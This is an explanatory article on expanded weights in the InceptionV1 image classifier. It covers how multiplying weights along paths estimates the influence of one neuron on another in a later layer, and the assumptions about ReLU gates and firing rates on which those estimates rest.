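# Expanded weights: estimating influence between distant layers of InceptionV1

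## InceptionV1 and the weights between its neurons

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Each of its layers takes the previous layer's output as input, and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, connect only adjacent layers. Researchers often want to know how neurons further apart affect each other, such as whether a detector of fine texture near the input increases or decreases the activity of a detector of object boundaries several layers later. An expanded weight estimates this influence by multiplying the weights along each route between the two neurons and adding the products, treating the non-linear steps along the way as linear. The estimate may be unreliable because those non-linear steps determine which routes carry a signal for a given image, so the sum may describe a connection that the network seldom uses or miss an important one.

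*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in assigning photographs to 1,000 classes. It later became a popular subject of interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. This was largely due to the circuits project, a series of articles that a group based at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021.

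In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the project's programme as claims they call deliberately speculative. They claim that the basic units of a network are features, such as curves or floppy ears, to which a neuron or a combination of neurons responds. They also claim that weights join these features into circuits, and that a person can read an algorithm from a circuit's weights. They suspect that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal. Part of the appeal was that claims about a small circuit are falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. However, their definition of a circuit allows connections only between neurons in adjacent layers.

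Reading weights beyond the first layer was unusual at the time. First-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so they make sense as small pictures, and researchers had often printed them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, which are complete but don't show what any stored value represents. The paper discusses how to put weights in context, how to deal with their large number, and how to study important interactions between neurons that aren't adjacent. It uses expanded weights to study these interactions.

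An advantage of weights over most other evidence about a network is that they are the same for every image. Researchers continued to hope for a description that holds in all contexts after the Distill project, and this hope also motivates *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study of a text model. The main obstacle, also described in that paper's introduction, is that one neuron's activation may contribute to several features at once.

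### Weights, neurons and gradients

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one number, an activation, for every position in the image, and the network computes them all in the same way. Here, "neuron" means a whole channel, as in the circuits articles. Some other work uses the word only for a channel at one particular position.

The weights between two such layers form an array with four indices: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Write $W[u,v,i,j]$ for the weight from input neuron $i$ to output neuron $j$ at an offset of $u$ columns and $v$ rows. If the output grid has the same spacing as the input grid, neuron $j$ first computes, at position $(x,y)$,

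$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W[u,v,i,j]\, a_i(x+u,\,y+v),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$ and $b_j$ is a constant, the bias. Fixing $i$ and $j$ leaves a small grid of numbers, the kernel, which is the whole of the direct connection between those two neurons. A layer with 3×3 kernels, 64 input neurons and 192 output neurons therefore has 12,288 kernels of nine weights each.

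Because the offsets are part of the index, a kernel can weight the same input differently at different positions. Olah and colleagues describe a car-detecting neuron in the middle of the network that responds to wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and to car windows at the top. A wheel in the upper half would be weaker evidence for a car, or evidence against one.

A positive weight excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. With an input activation of 4, a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum and a weight of −0.5 subtracts 2.

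The neuron then passes its sum through a ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a sum of 3 unchanged and turns a sum of −3 into 0. The ReLU acts as a gate that is on for positive sums and off for negative ones. In at least some neurons, the gate is often off. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1 fire at only 10% of image positions.

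Max pooling is the other non-linear step that matters in the early layers. It slides a small window over each channel separately and keeps the largest value in each window. For example, from the activations 1, 7, 2 and 4, it keeps the 7. Max pooling has no weights, and which position has the largest value depends on the image.

The gradient of a later neuron with respect to an earlier one is the rate at which the later activation changes as the earlier one rises. If increasing the earlier activation by 0.01 increases the later one by 0.02, the gradient is 2. *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (2019) explains that, on a single image, each ReLU amounts to a mask of ones and zeros, and each max pooling step amounts to a fixed, uneven selection of positions. Once these masks and selections are fixed, only additions and multiplications by weights remain, and they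 determine the gradient exactly. A different image can produce different masks, and therefore a different gradient, even though the weights are the same.

### The first five layers

The circuits researchers did much of their detailed work on the five layers nearest the input, and most examples of expanded weights come from those layers. The layers' names come from Lucid, a software library for visualizing networks that includes a copy of InceptionV1. The sizes below are the ones Szegedy and colleagues published.

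The input is a colour image of 224×224 pixels. The first layer, conv2d0, applies 7×7 kernels at every second pixel and has 64 neurons, most of which detect edges or contrasts between colours. Its output is a 112×112 grid. Max pooling over 3×3 windows, again at every second position, reduces the grid to 56×56.

The layer after the pooling, conv2d1, also has 64 neurons. Its kernels are 1×1, with a single weight for each pair of neurons, so it mixes channels without using neighbouring positions. The next layer, conv2d2, has 3×3 kernels and 192 neurons, and it receives the output of conv2d1 with no pooling in between. A second 3×3 max pooling step then reduces the grid to 28×28. Some copies of the network have a further non-linear step here. In a version that MIT CSAIL hosts, a normalization between conv2d2 and the pooling divides each activation by a quantity that depends on neighbouring channels.

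The remaining two layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, are Inception modules. Szegedy and colleagues wanted each stage to combine patterns at several spatial scales, so a module sends its input through four parallel branches and stacks their outputs into one list of channels. One branch is a single 1×1 convolution. Two others end in a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution, respectively. Large kernels over many channels take a lot of computation, so each of these two branches begins with a bottleneck layer, a 1×1 convolution (with its own ReLU) that reduces the number of channels. The fourth branch applies max pooling and then a 1×1 convolution.

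| Branch | Neurons in mixed3a | Neurons in mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution | 64 | 128 |
| Bottleneck, then 3×3 convolution | 128 (bottleneck of 96) | 192 (bottleneck of 128) |
| Bottleneck, then 5×5 convolution | 32 (bottleneck of 16) | 96 (bottleneck of 32) |
| Max pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 32 | 64 |
| Total | 256 | 480 |

Both modules keep the 28×28 grid, and another max pooling step follows mixed3b. The five layers together have 64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480 = 1,056 neurons, not counting the channels inside the bottlenecks.

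By mixed3a, one step on the grid corresponds to eight pixels of the original image, and a neuron at the end of the 5×5 branch of mixed3b can draw on a patch 91 pixels wide. This width allows neurons so near the input to respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, as Olah and colleagues found in mixed3b.

Even in adjacent layers, many neurons have no direct weights between them. Of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, only the 128 in the plain 1×1 branch have weights that attach directly to the neurons of mixed3a. Another 288 sit behind a bottleneck, and 64 sit behind a pooling step. To get one kernel for each pair of neurons in these two layers, a researcher must multiply weights together or find a linear substitute for pooling. Approximation is therefore needed even between adjacent layers.

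### How a neuron gets a label

To interpret a kernel between neuron 89 of one layer and neuron 345 of another, a researcher needs to know what the two neurons respond to. The circuits researchers relied mainly on feature visualization, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes in detail. The procedure starts with an image of random noise. The researcher computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. After many rounds the image shows a pattern that strongly activates the neuron, such as a curve at one orientation or a patch of fur. Every part of the pattern is there because it raises the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire. A collection of photographs that activate the neuron might show only things that tend to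 accompany the cause.

Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns that do not occur in real photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suppress these patterns by, for example, shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each round.

A harder problem is that one image may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. The visualization of a neuron in mixed4a, a layer just past the first five, seemed to show the top of a dog's head. Generating several images that differed from one another suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture in general, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Other neurons have no single label. One in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs; the circuits researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

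Voss and colleagues liken a feature visualization to an automatic variable name in a program. The comparison is apt, partly because a variable name can be wrong even when the arithmetic around it is right. Similarly, a reader who has the wrong idea of the neuron at either end of an expanded weight may misinterpret the weight, even if it is computed correctly.

### Three meanings of influence

An expanded weight estimates the influence of one neuron on another, but influence can mean several things. It can mean the gradient on one input, which gives the effect on the later neuron of a small change in the earlier one for a single image. It can mean the average of that gradient over many real images. It can also mean the effect of ablation. In that case, the researcher removes the earlier neuron, usually by setting its activation to zero, and records how much the later one changes.

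These come apart even in the smallest possible case. Suppose neuron C receives input from neuron A alone, with a weight of 2 and a bias of −3, so that its output is $\max(0,\,2A-3)$. On three images with different activations of A:

| Activation of A | Output of C | Gradient of C with respect to A | Fall in C after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

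The weight is 2 for all three images. The gradient is 2 or 0 depending on the gate, and averages about 1.3. The average effect of ablation is about 2.7. The effect of ablation depends on how active A was to begin with, which the gradient does not measure. Ablation is also a large change, so it may push C past the point where its gate switches.

The gradient and the effect of ablation can differ even more when one neuron inhibits another. Suppose the output of C is $\max(0,\,5-2A)$ and A has an activation of 3. C is then off, and a small change in A would not turn it on, so the gradient of C with respect to A is zero. Yet ablating A would raise C from 0 to 5, because A's inhibition was keeping C off.

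Still, for a direct connection between two neurons, the weight is a fair guide to the gradient. The gradient along that connection is either the weight or zero, so the weight never has the wrong sign, and the average gradient is the weight multiplied by the fraction of cases in which the later neuron fires. If that neuron fires at 10% of positions, the average gradient is a tenth of the weight. This no longer holds across several layers, because many paths with different signs may connect the same two neurons, and which paths are active depends on the image.

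An expanded weight does not match any of the three by definition. Voss and colleagues generally compute it as the gradient of an altered network, in which they ignore the non-linear steps or replace them with linear ones. It is closest in form to an average gradient because it belongs to no particular image, but it is not averaged over real images.

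## How an expanded weight is computed

The calculation is simplest in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer and there are no image positions to keep track of. Suppose neurons A and B both feed two intermediate neurons, P and Q, which in turn feed a later neuron, C. Four paths lead to C:

| Path | Product of weights |
|---|---|
| A to P to C | 2 × 3 = 6 |
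| A to Q to C | −1 × 4 = −4 |
| B to P to C | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| B to Q to C | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The expanded weight from A to C is 6 − 4 = 2, and the one from B to C is 3 + 12 = 15. If P and Q had no ReLUs, raising A or B by 1 would change C's input by exactly these amounts. For example, raising A by 1 would raise P by 2 and lower Q by 1, which would add 6 to C's input and subtract 4 from it.

For layers of any size, let $W_1[i,k]$ be the weight from earlier neuron $i$ to intermediate neuron $k$, and $W_2[k,j]$ the weight from $k$ to later neuron $j$. The expanded weight is then

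$$E[i,j] = \sum_k W_1[i,k]\,W_2[k,j].$$

The matrix of expanded weights is the ordinary matrix product $E = W_1W_2$, where each weight matrix has a row for every input neuron and a column for every output neuron. A third layer adds a third factor, $E = W_1W_2W_3$, and the number of paths grows quickly. In InceptionV1, a path from conv2d1 to the 3×3 branch of mixed3a goes through one of 192 neurons in conv2d2 and one of 96 in the bottleneck. Each expanded weight between those layers therefore combines 192 × 96 = 18,432 sequences of neurons, not counting the different positions each can take.

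The product is exact if there is no non-linear step between the layers. Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann (2018) use this in *ExpandNets* to train small networks. They replace each linear layer with several consecutive linear layers, because extra weights typically help training, and afterwards multiply the weights back together into a single layer. They call the first step expansion, which is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning here.

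Researchers multiplied weights along paths long before the circuits project. In *Illuminating the "black box"*, Olden and Jackson (2002) used the same formula to estimate how much each input variable contributes to the output of a network with one hidden layer. For each input, their connection-weight method multiplies the weight into each hidden neuron by the weight out of it and adds the products. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008) worked with images in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* and drew a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) discussed this technique in *Visualizing higher-layer features of a deep network*. Like an expanded weight, both the connection-weight method and the weighted sum of filters leave out the non-linear step between the layers.

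### Convolutional layers

In a convolutional network, a path passes through particular positions as well as particular neurons. Leaving out biases and ReLUs, two consecutive convolutions compute

$$h_k(x,y) = \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W_1[u,v,i,k]\,a_i(x+u,\,y+v),$$

$$z_j(x,y) = \sum_k \sum_{s,t} W_2[s,t,k,j]\,h_k(x+s,\,y+t).$$

Substituting the first line into the second shows that neuron $j$ at position $(x,y)$ receives the earlier activation $a_i(x+s+u,\,y+t+v)$. The offsets of the two steps add up. If the later neuron takes its input from one column to the right, and that intermediate neuron takes its own from another column to the right, the path starts two columns to the right. Several pairs of offsets can have the same total, so the expanded weight at a total offset of $p$ columns and $q$ rows is a sum over all such pairs and over all intermediate neurons:

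$$E[p,q,i,j] = \sum_k \;\sum_{\substack{s+u=p\\ t+v=q}} W_1[u,v,i,k]\,W_2[s,t,k,j].$$

The result has the same four indices as the weights of a single layer. Fixing $i$ and $j$ leaves an expanded kernel, which a researcher can draw and read like any other kernel.

A small example in one dimension shows where the entries come from. Neuron A feeds two intermediate neurons, P and Q, which both feed a later neuron C. The kernels from A to P and from P to C are both (1, −1). The kernels from A to Q and from Q to C are both (1, 1). In each kernel, the first number applies at offset 0 and the second at offset 1.

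| Total offset | Paths through P | Paths through Q | Expanded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −2 | (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 × −1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |

P contributes the kernel (1, −2, 1) and Q contributes (1, 2, 1), so the expanded kernel from A to C is (2, 0, 2).

The 2 at offset 0 means that, without the ReLUs, raising A by 1 at C's own position raises C by 2. Half of the increase comes through P and half through Q.

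The entry at offset 2 is also 2, but here the path through P contains two negative weights. A inhibits P at this offset and P inhibits C, so increasing A reduces P's inhibition of C. In the real network, this happens only while P is on, since inhibition cannot lower the output of a neuron that is already off.

The 0 in the middle is the sum of four paths, each with a product of 1 or −1. They cancel, so the expanded kernel does not show them. If A's activations at the three positions are 0, 3 and 0, P's sums at its two positions are −3 and 3, and Q's are 3 and 3. Without ReLUs, C receives −3 − 3 + 3 + 3 = 0, as the expanded kernel predicts. With the ReLUs restored, P's first value becomes 0 and C receives 0 − 3 + 3 + 3 = 3.

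*Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes the same rule for combining kernels in a more general theory. It approximates whole networks with a series whose first-order term is an ordinary convolution. The higher-order terms multiply together input values at two or more positions, so the series can capture effects that depend on a combination of inputs. An expanded weight has no such terms and therefore omits any effect that one neuron has only in the presence of another.

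Li and colleagues also discuss a difference in notation that can cause mistakes in code. In signal processing, convolution subtracts the offset from the position, while the operation called convolution in neural networks adds it. The second operation is known as correlation in signal processing, and flipping the kernel converts one into the other. Combining two kernels from a network requires the signal-processing version of convolution, because only that version adds the two kernels' offsets together. It combines (1, 2) and (1, 3) into the expanded kernel (1, 5, 6), the coefficients of $(1+2x)(1+3x)$. Sliding one kernel across the other with a neural network library's convolution function instead gives (3, 7, 2) or (2, 7, 3), depending on the order.

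### The size of an expanded kernel

An expanded kernel is wider than either of the kernels that go into it. If both convolutions have a stride of 1, meaning that they apply their kernels at every position, kernels of widths $k_1$ and $k_2$ give an expanded kernel of width

$$k_1 + k_2 - 1.$$

In the example above, two kernels of width 2 combined into one of width 3. Two 3×3 kernels combine into a 5×5 kernel, and a 1×1 kernel adds no width.

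With a larger stride in the first layer, neighbouring intermediate positions are further apart on the earlier grid. If the first layer applies its kernel at every $s_1$-th position, an offset of 1 in the second layer corresponds to $s_1$ positions on the earlier grid, and the width becomes

$$k_1 + s_1(k_2 - 1).$$

A stride of 2 in the first layer would change the expanded kernel of the example from (2, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 0, 2). The paths through P would give (1, −1, −1, 1) and those through Q would give (1, 1, 1, 1). P and Q would each have only one path for each offset, so all the remaining cancellation would be between them. The stride of the second layer doesn't affect the width of the expanded kernel, because it determines only where the network applies the kernel.

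For a longer chain, each layer adds its own width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it:

$$k = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m.$$

This formula gives a receptive field 91 pixels wide for a neuron at the end of the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Pooling windows count as kernels, and the bottlenecks add no width because they are 1×1.

| Step | Kernel or window width | Pixels per step on its input grid | Pixels added | Total width |
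|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| mixed3a, 5×5 branch | 5 | 8 | 32 | 59 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 5 | 8 | 32 | 91 |

The expanded kernel from a conv2d2 neuron to the same mixed3b neuron starts further along the chain and spans 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 positions in each direction on conv2d2's 56×56 grid.

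Entries in an expanded kernel sum different numbers of products. When two 3×3 kernels combine into a 5×5 one, one pair of offsets leads to each corner and nine pairs lead to the centre. If the weights were random, with independent signs and similar sizes, a typical centre entry would be three times as large as a typical corner entry, because the typical size of a random sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. If a kernel fades towards its edges, part of that fading may therefore come from this count rather than from anything the network learned.

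The formula also fails at the border of the image. Convolutions usually treat positions beyond the edge of the grid as zeros, including in the intermediate layer. The expanded kernel includes paths through those positions, but these paths don't exist in the network. The kernel is valid for later neurons far enough from the border that all their paths stay within the grid.

### Taking a gradient instead of multiplying

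Programming these sums by hand is laborious for a network with strides, branches and pooling. The gradient method of *Visualizing Weights* avoids this work by using the software that computes gradients during training. After making the relevant part of the network linear, the researcher chooses one later neuron at one position and computes its gradient with respect to every activation in the earlier layer. This gradient is the expanded kernel from every earlier neuron to the chosen one, surrounded by zeros at positions too far away to affect it.

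The gradient equals the sum over paths because, in the linear network, the later neuron's value has the form

$$z_j(x,y) = c_j + \sum_i \sum_{p,q} E[p,q,i,j]\,a_i(x+p,\,y+q),$$

where $c_j$ is a constant. Its derivative with respect to $a_i(x+p,\,y+q)$ is the coefficient of that activation, $E[p,q,i,j]$. Unlike the gradient of the real network, it is the same for every input, so any input will do, including a blank image.

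The software computes the same number by working backwards. In the one-dimensional example, it starts with a derivative of 1 at C. Multiplying by the second kernels gives derivatives of 1 and −1 at P's two positions, and 1 and 1 at Q's. It then multiplies each of these by the first kernels and adds the results that reach the same position of A. For the middle position, the two contributions through P are −1 and −1, and the two through Q are 1 and 1, so all four add up to 0, as before. The software doesn't have to list the paths, because it adds up all the contributions to a neuron before moving back another layer.

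One backward pass computes the expanded weights from all earlier neurons to one later neuron. Finding every expanded kernel from conv2d2 to mixed3b therefore takes 480 passes, one for each neuron in mixed3b.

The constant $c_j$ contains the biases, which disappear when the software takes the derivative. Suppose P and Q in the fully connected example had biases of 5 and −1. In the linear network, they would add 5 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 11 to C regardless of A and B, and the expanded weights would stay at 2 and 15. In the real network, biases help determine which gates are on. If P had a bias of −100 and its inputs never added more than 10, P would never fire, but the expanded weight would still count every path through it in full.

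*Visualizing Weights* has two companion notebooks that combine code with explanation. Chris Olah wrote one for Lucid, which uses TensorFlow, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote the other for Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch. Pull request 574, a proposed change to Captum, describes an option to replace ReLUs with layers that pass on their input unchanged, and max pooling with average pooling. Average pooling over a 3×3 window is a convolution whose nine weights are all 1/9, so it fits into the formula for expanded weights, although its output can differ considerably from the maximum it replaces. The copy of InceptionV1 with a normalization step after conv2d2 also needs a linear substitute for that step.

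Replacing a ReLU with an empty layer gives it a slope of 1, as if the gate were always on. One could also argue for a slope of ½, as if the gate were on half the time. The choice doesn't affect comparisons if every path crosses the same number of ReLUs, since all the products shrink by the same factor. In InceptionV1, however, a path through the 1×1 branch of mixed3a crosses one ReLU there, while a path through a bottleneck crosses two. If the products along two such paths are 4 and −6, respectively, their sum is −2 with a slope of 1, but 4 × ½ − 6 × ¼ = 0.5 with a slope of ½. The choice of slope can therefore change even the sign of an expanded weight.

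### Reasons for expanding weights

According to *Visualizing Weights*, another advantage of the gradient method is that a researcher doesn't need to know how a network stores its weights. This is convenient with an unfamiliar model, and it matters more when no single stored array holds the weights between the two layers being studied.

Separable convolutions are one such case. They save computation by splitting a convolution into two steps. Typically, the first applies a small kernel to each channel separately, and the second mixes the channels with 1×1 weights. If the first step applies (1, 2, 1) to a channel and the second multiplies the result by 3, the kernel between the two neurons is (3, 6, 3), but the network stores only the factors. With no non-linear step in between, the expanded weight recovers the kernel exactly.

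Distant neurons can also have a linear connection. In a network with residual connections, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so an early neuron's contribution can pass unchanged through these additions and reach the input weights of a much later neuron. The weights between adjacent layers don't show this connection, but the product of the weights at its two ends measures it directly.

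In InceptionV1, the most important use of expanded weights is to skip bottlenecks. *Visualizing Weights* reports that bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic because they have to carry so much information, which makes the kernels between these neurons and later ones hard to interpret. Expanding the weights connects a later neuron to the wider layer before the bottleneck, whose neurons are usually easier to label. The bottleneck's ReLU makes this product an approximation, unlike the product for a separable convolution.

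The same reasoning applies to an ordinary layer that behaves almost linearly. If most of the intermediate neurons that matter are on for most relevant images, their ReLUs have little effect, and the expanded weight will be close to the true gradient. The weights alone don't guarantee this, so a researcher has to run the network on images to find out how often those neurons are off.

### Comparing expanded weights

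A layer has too many kernels to read them all, so the circuits researchers generally looked at the largest weights. To rank kernels by size, each one must be reduced to a single number. One option is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 2.4 for (1, −2, 1) and 2.8 for (2, 0, 2). Another is the sum of the entries, which gives the effect of raising the earlier neuron's activation equally at every position. The sum is 0 for the first kernel and 4 for the second, so a ranking by sums would miss the first kernel even though it responds strongly to differences between neighbouring positions.

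Rankings also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations. Suppose the expanded weight to neuron C is 0.1 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B, but A's activation is typically 60 when it fires and B's is 1. In the linear network, A then adds 6 to C, while B adds only 2 even though its weight is 20 times as large.

These scales are partly arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Dividing all the neuron's outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. If the neuron is in the middle of the paths, the two factors also cancel within each product, so the expanded weight does not change. If the neuron is at the start of the paths, only its outgoing weights enter the product, so the expanded weight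 falls to a tenth. If it is at the end, only its incoming weights enter, so the expanded weight becomes ten times as large.

A partial remedy is to multiply each expanded weight by the earlier neuron's typical activation on real images before ranking. Comparing later neurons similarly requires dividing by each later neuron's typical activation. Interpreting the shape of a single expanded kernel requires neither correction, because all its entries connect the same two neurons.

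Even a well-scaled ranking of weights needs a cutoff. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights that soon becomes impractical to inspect, and leaves open how much of a network's behaviour depends on it.

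## What is assumed when ReLUs are ignored

An expanded weight treats the gate of every intermediate ReLU as always on, but in the real network, a path passes on a small change in the earlier neuron only if every gate along it is on. The justification associated with *Visualizing Weights* is that an expanded weight is proportional to the average gradient, provided that all neurons fire equally often and independently.

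### The gradient as a sum over paths

In the earlier fully connected example, neuron A reached C through P with a product of 6 and through Q with a product of −4. The gradient of C's input with respect to A depends on the gates of P and Q:

| Gate of P | Gate of Q | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| On | Off | 6 |
| Off | On | −4 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

The expanded weight is 2, which is the gradient only for images that turn both gates on.

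The same holds for any number of layers. For a path $\pi$ from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, let $w_\pi$ be the product of the weights along it. Let $g_\pi$ be the product of its gates, which is 1 if every intermediate neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise. The gradient on one input is

$$G[i,j] = \sum_\pi w_\pi\, g_\pi,$$

and the expanded weight is the same sum with every $g_\pi$ set to 1. The formula stops at the later neuron's input. Including that neuron's own ReLU would add one more gate to every path.

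Only the gates change from one input to another. The average gradient over many inputs is therefore

$$\overline{G}[i,j] = \sum_\pi w_\pi\, r_\pi,$$

where $r_\pi$ is the fraction of inputs on which the whole path is on. This formula is exact. In a convolutional layer, a path also runs through particular positions, so $r_\pi$ is a fraction of image positions rather than of whole images.

Now suppose that every intermediate neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others. A path that crosses $n$ ReLUs is then on for a fraction $p^n$ of inputs. If all the paths cross the same number of ReLUs, this factor comes out of the sum:

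$$\overline{G}[i,j] = p^n \sum_\pi w_\pi = p^n E[i,j].$$

With two intermediate layers and neurons that fire half the time, the average gradient is a quarter of the expanded weight. This factor is the same for every pair of neurons that the expanded weights connect, so the weights have the right signs and the right order. If some paths cross more ReLUs than others, as in an Inception module, giving each ReLU a slope of $p$, the fraction of the time its neuron fires, instead of 1 gives the average gradient.

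Using an expanded weight as a measure of influence therefore depends on four premises:

1. With its gates fixed, the network is linear.
2. All the intermediate neurons fire equally often.
3. The gates along a path are independent of one another.
4. The average gradient is the kind of influence the researcher wants to know about.

### Linearity with fixed gates

The first premise is true of any network made only of convolutions and ReLUs. It is also true of networks with max pooling if the pooling selections are fixed too. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2020) groups a network's possible inputs into regions, one for each pattern of gates.

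Some copies of InceptionV1 include a normalization step whose gradient changes from image to image even when every ReLU gate is fixed, so ignoring the ReLUs does not make these copies linear.

An expanded weight is the gradient in the region where all the intermediate neurons are on, but that region may be empty. Suppose neuron A is the only input to P and Q, which compute $\max(0,\,A-2)$ and $\max(0,\,1-A)$, and C receives $5P + 2Q$. The expanded weight from A to C is 5 − 2 = 3. P is on only when A is above 2 and Q only when A is below 1, so they are never on together. The real gradient is 5 when A is above 2, −2 when A is below 1, and 0 in between.

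### Unequal firing rates

With a single layer of ReLUs between the two neurons, each path has only one gate. If neuron $k$ fires on a fraction $p_k$ of inputs, then

$$\overline{G}[i,j] = \sum_k W_1[i,k]\,p_k\,W_2[k,j].$$

The average influence is proportional to the expanded weight if the intermediate neurons all fire equally often. It doesn't matter whether they fire together, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated.

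Unequal rates can reverse the sign. Suppose one path has a product of 3 and passes through a neuron that fires on 2% of inputs, while another has a product of −1 and passes through a neuron that fires on 60%. The expanded weight is 3 − 1 = 2. The average gradient is

$$3 \times 0.02 - 1 \times 0.6 = -0.54.$$

An increase in the earlier neuron lowers the later neuron's input on at least 58% of inputs and raises it on only 2%. A researcher relying on the expanded weight would call this connection excitatory.

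The sign came out wrong because the firing rates differ by a factor of 30 but the products by only a factor of 3. More generally, a positive expanded weight is sure to have the right sign if the ratio of the sum of its positive products to the sum of its negative ones exceeds the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest. InceptionV1's curve detectors fire at about 10% of positions. If they shared a layer with neurons that fired at 60%, the positive products would have to add up to more than six times the negative ones to guarantee the right sign. Few expanded weights that combine hundreds of paths are likely to have a ratio that high.

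Equal rates are sufficient but not strictly necessary. If there are $N$ paths and $\bar r$ is the average of their rates, the average gradient splits into two parts:

$$\overline{G}[i,j] = \bar r\,E[i,j] + N\,\mathrm{cov}(w_\pi, r_\pi).$$

The covariance is positive if paths with larger products tend to be on more often, and negative if they tend to be on less often. In the example, the average rate is 0.31, so the first part is 0.31 × 2 = 0.62. The second part is −1.16, so the total is −0.54.

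If firing rates were unrelated to the weights, the covariance would be small and differences in rate would partly average out over many paths. The expanded weight could then be a fair guide to the average gradient, even with unequal rates. But this is least likely to help when the expanded weight is close to zero, because it then contributes almost nothing to the average gradient. The gradient depends almost entirely on the covariance, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

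A researcher can correct for unequal rates by running the network on a sample of images, recording how often each intermediate neuron fires, and multiplying each path through that neuron by its rate. In matrix form, the corrected expanded weights are $W_1 D W_2$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of firing rates. This replaces each ReLU with a linear function whose slope is the neuron's firing rate. With one intermediate layer, the result is exactly the average gradient over the sample.

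### Gates that depend on each other

With two or more intermediate layers, individual firing rates are not enough, because a path through neuron $k$ and then neuron $m$ is on only when both neurons are on. The path's rate is their joint firing rate, which equals the product of their individual rates if the neurons fire independently.

Suppose neurons P and R are in successive layers, and each fires on half of inputs but never on the same ones. A path through both is then never active, so it adds nothing to the average gradient, whatever its weights are. If we assumed that P and R fired independently, we would wrongly count the path as active on a quarter of inputs.

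This could easily happen if P inhibits R. Suppose P's activation is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and R computes $\max(0,\,1-2P)$. R is then on exactly when P is off. Suppose there is also a second path through two other neurons, S and T. S also alternates between 1 and 0, and T copies it, so T is on exactly when S is.

| Path | Product of weights | Contribution if gates were independent | Actual contribution |
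|---|---|---|---|
| A to P to R to C | 2 × −2 × −1 = 4 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| A to S to T to C | 1 × 1 × −1 = −1 | −1 × 0.25 = −0.25 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

All four intermediate neurons fire exactly half the time, so the assumption of equal firing rates holds, but the expanded weight still has the wrong sign. Multiplying each path by its neurons' firing rates scales both paths down by the same amount, so the result, 0.75, also has the wrong sign.

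The example also suggests why joint rates probably depend on the weights. Two intermediate neurons are more likely to fire together if the weight between them is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Other inputs can outweigh this tendency, but on the whole an expanded weight probably overstates the influence of paths on which one intermediate neuron inhibits the next. Independence is especially implausible in an image classifier, where later neurons detect combinations of what earlier ones detect. For example, wheel detectors excite InceptionV1's car detector, so it should fire more often when they do.

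Assuming that neurons fire independently can cause large errors when they fire rarely. If two neurons each fire at 10% of positions, independence implies that both fire at 1%. The true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the assumption may understate a path's contribution by up to a factor of ten, or up to 100 for three such neurons.

Strict independence is also impossible for a large enough set of neurons. If all the gates in a layer were independent, every combination of on and off would occur on some input. Xiong and colleagues restate an earlier formula showing that a ReLU layer of 10 neurons with 2 input values can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations. A layer with more neurons than input values can never produce them all. InceptionV1's first layer computes 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 activations from 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, so its gates cannot all be independent.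 The derivation only needs independence among the few neurons on any one path, which this argument doesn't rule out.

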